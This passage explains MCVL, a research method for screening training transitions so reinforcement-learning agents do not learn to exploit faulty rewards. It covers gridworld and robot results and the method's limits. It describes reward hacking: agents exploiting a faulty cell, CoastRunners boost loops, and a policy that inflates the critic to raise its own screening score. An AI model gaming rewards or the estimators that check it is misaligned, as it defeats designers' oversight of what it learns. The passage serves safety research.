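Their method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), screens the training data instead. A transition is a record of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. When a new one arrives, MCVL does the following:

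1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new transition and one without it.
2. It runs both resulting policies for n steps from the same starting states.
3. It scores these runs with the agent's current reward model and critic, which stay frozen during the comparison.
4. It keeps the transition if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other. Otherwise, it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

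The score is the truncated objective with predicted rewards:

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γ^(n−1) r̂_(n−1) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

In one gridworld, the agent has to move a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives a reward of 5 whenever the agent uses it to push the box down. The reward model was trained before the agent reached this cell, so it doesn't predict the extra reward. The copy that learns to seek this reward therefore scores lower, and MCVL discards the transition.

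If the score is always within ε of the true return under the intended reward, MCVL rejects every transition that would lower that return by more than 2ε. It also never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. With an exact simulation and enough runs, ε is at most

(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the critic, both measured against the intended reward. For γ = 0.95, ε_R = 0.01 and ε_Q = 1, this limit is 0.82 with 5 steps and 0.37 with 30. Longer runs help here because the reward model is much more accurate than the critic.

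Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each. Ordinary agents learned to exploit the faulty rewards, while agents trained with MCVL performed about as well as those trained on the intended reward. On the robots, training with MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

Much of this success may come from the clean data used to train the reward model. When the team froze that model after pretraining and accepted every transition without screening, the agent still did as well in five of the seven tasks as one trained on the intended reward. The screening clearly helped in one gridworld, where the frozen model was inaccurate. In another, MCVL worked only when given a correct simulation, which ordinary agents did not have, so the comparison was unfair.

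Without any clean data, MCVL did no better than an ordinary agent. For the gridworlds, the team built versions with the exploit removed, which required knowing what the exploit was. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the faulty rewards. A team training a language model would need examples free of exploits it may not yet know about. Each check in the gridworlds also trained two copies for 500 to 7,500 updates, depending on the task, which would be impractical for a large model.

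### Can a policy exploit MCVL's own estimator?

MCVL relies on a learned reward model and a critic, and a policy can exploit either. In one run on the four-legged robot with the frozen reward model and no screening, the policy drove its predicted return far above any achievable value while its true performance collapsed. The policy does not train on the screening score, so screening puts less direct pressure on the estimator. However, the critic that guides the policy also supplies the last term of that score. If the critic overrates a state by 10, ending a run there raises the policy's screening score by 7.7 with 5-step runs and by 2.1 with 30-step runs.

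Short runs caused mistakes in preliminary tests. The honest policy sometimes had to cross several states with low rewards before reaching a better region, so an exploiting policy scored higher by staying in place. Longer runs fixed these mistakes.

MCVL also cannot reject an exploit to which the reward model already assigns high reward. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent can earn points by collecting boosts repeatedly instead of finishing the course. If the reward model learns from the clean data to assign high reward to boosts, MCVL's check will accept this behaviour. To save time, MCVL skips the check whenever the observed reward is close to the prediction.

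The screening could even preserve an error in the reward model. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 5 for an action that actually yields 1. The surprising reward triggers a check, and the copy that learns from it starts to avoid the action. The frozen estimator still assigns 5 to that action, so this copy scores lower and MCVL discards the record that would have corrected the error. Opryshko and colleagues warn more generally that a poor initial estimator can entrench bad preferences, but they did not search for transitions that it scores wrongly.
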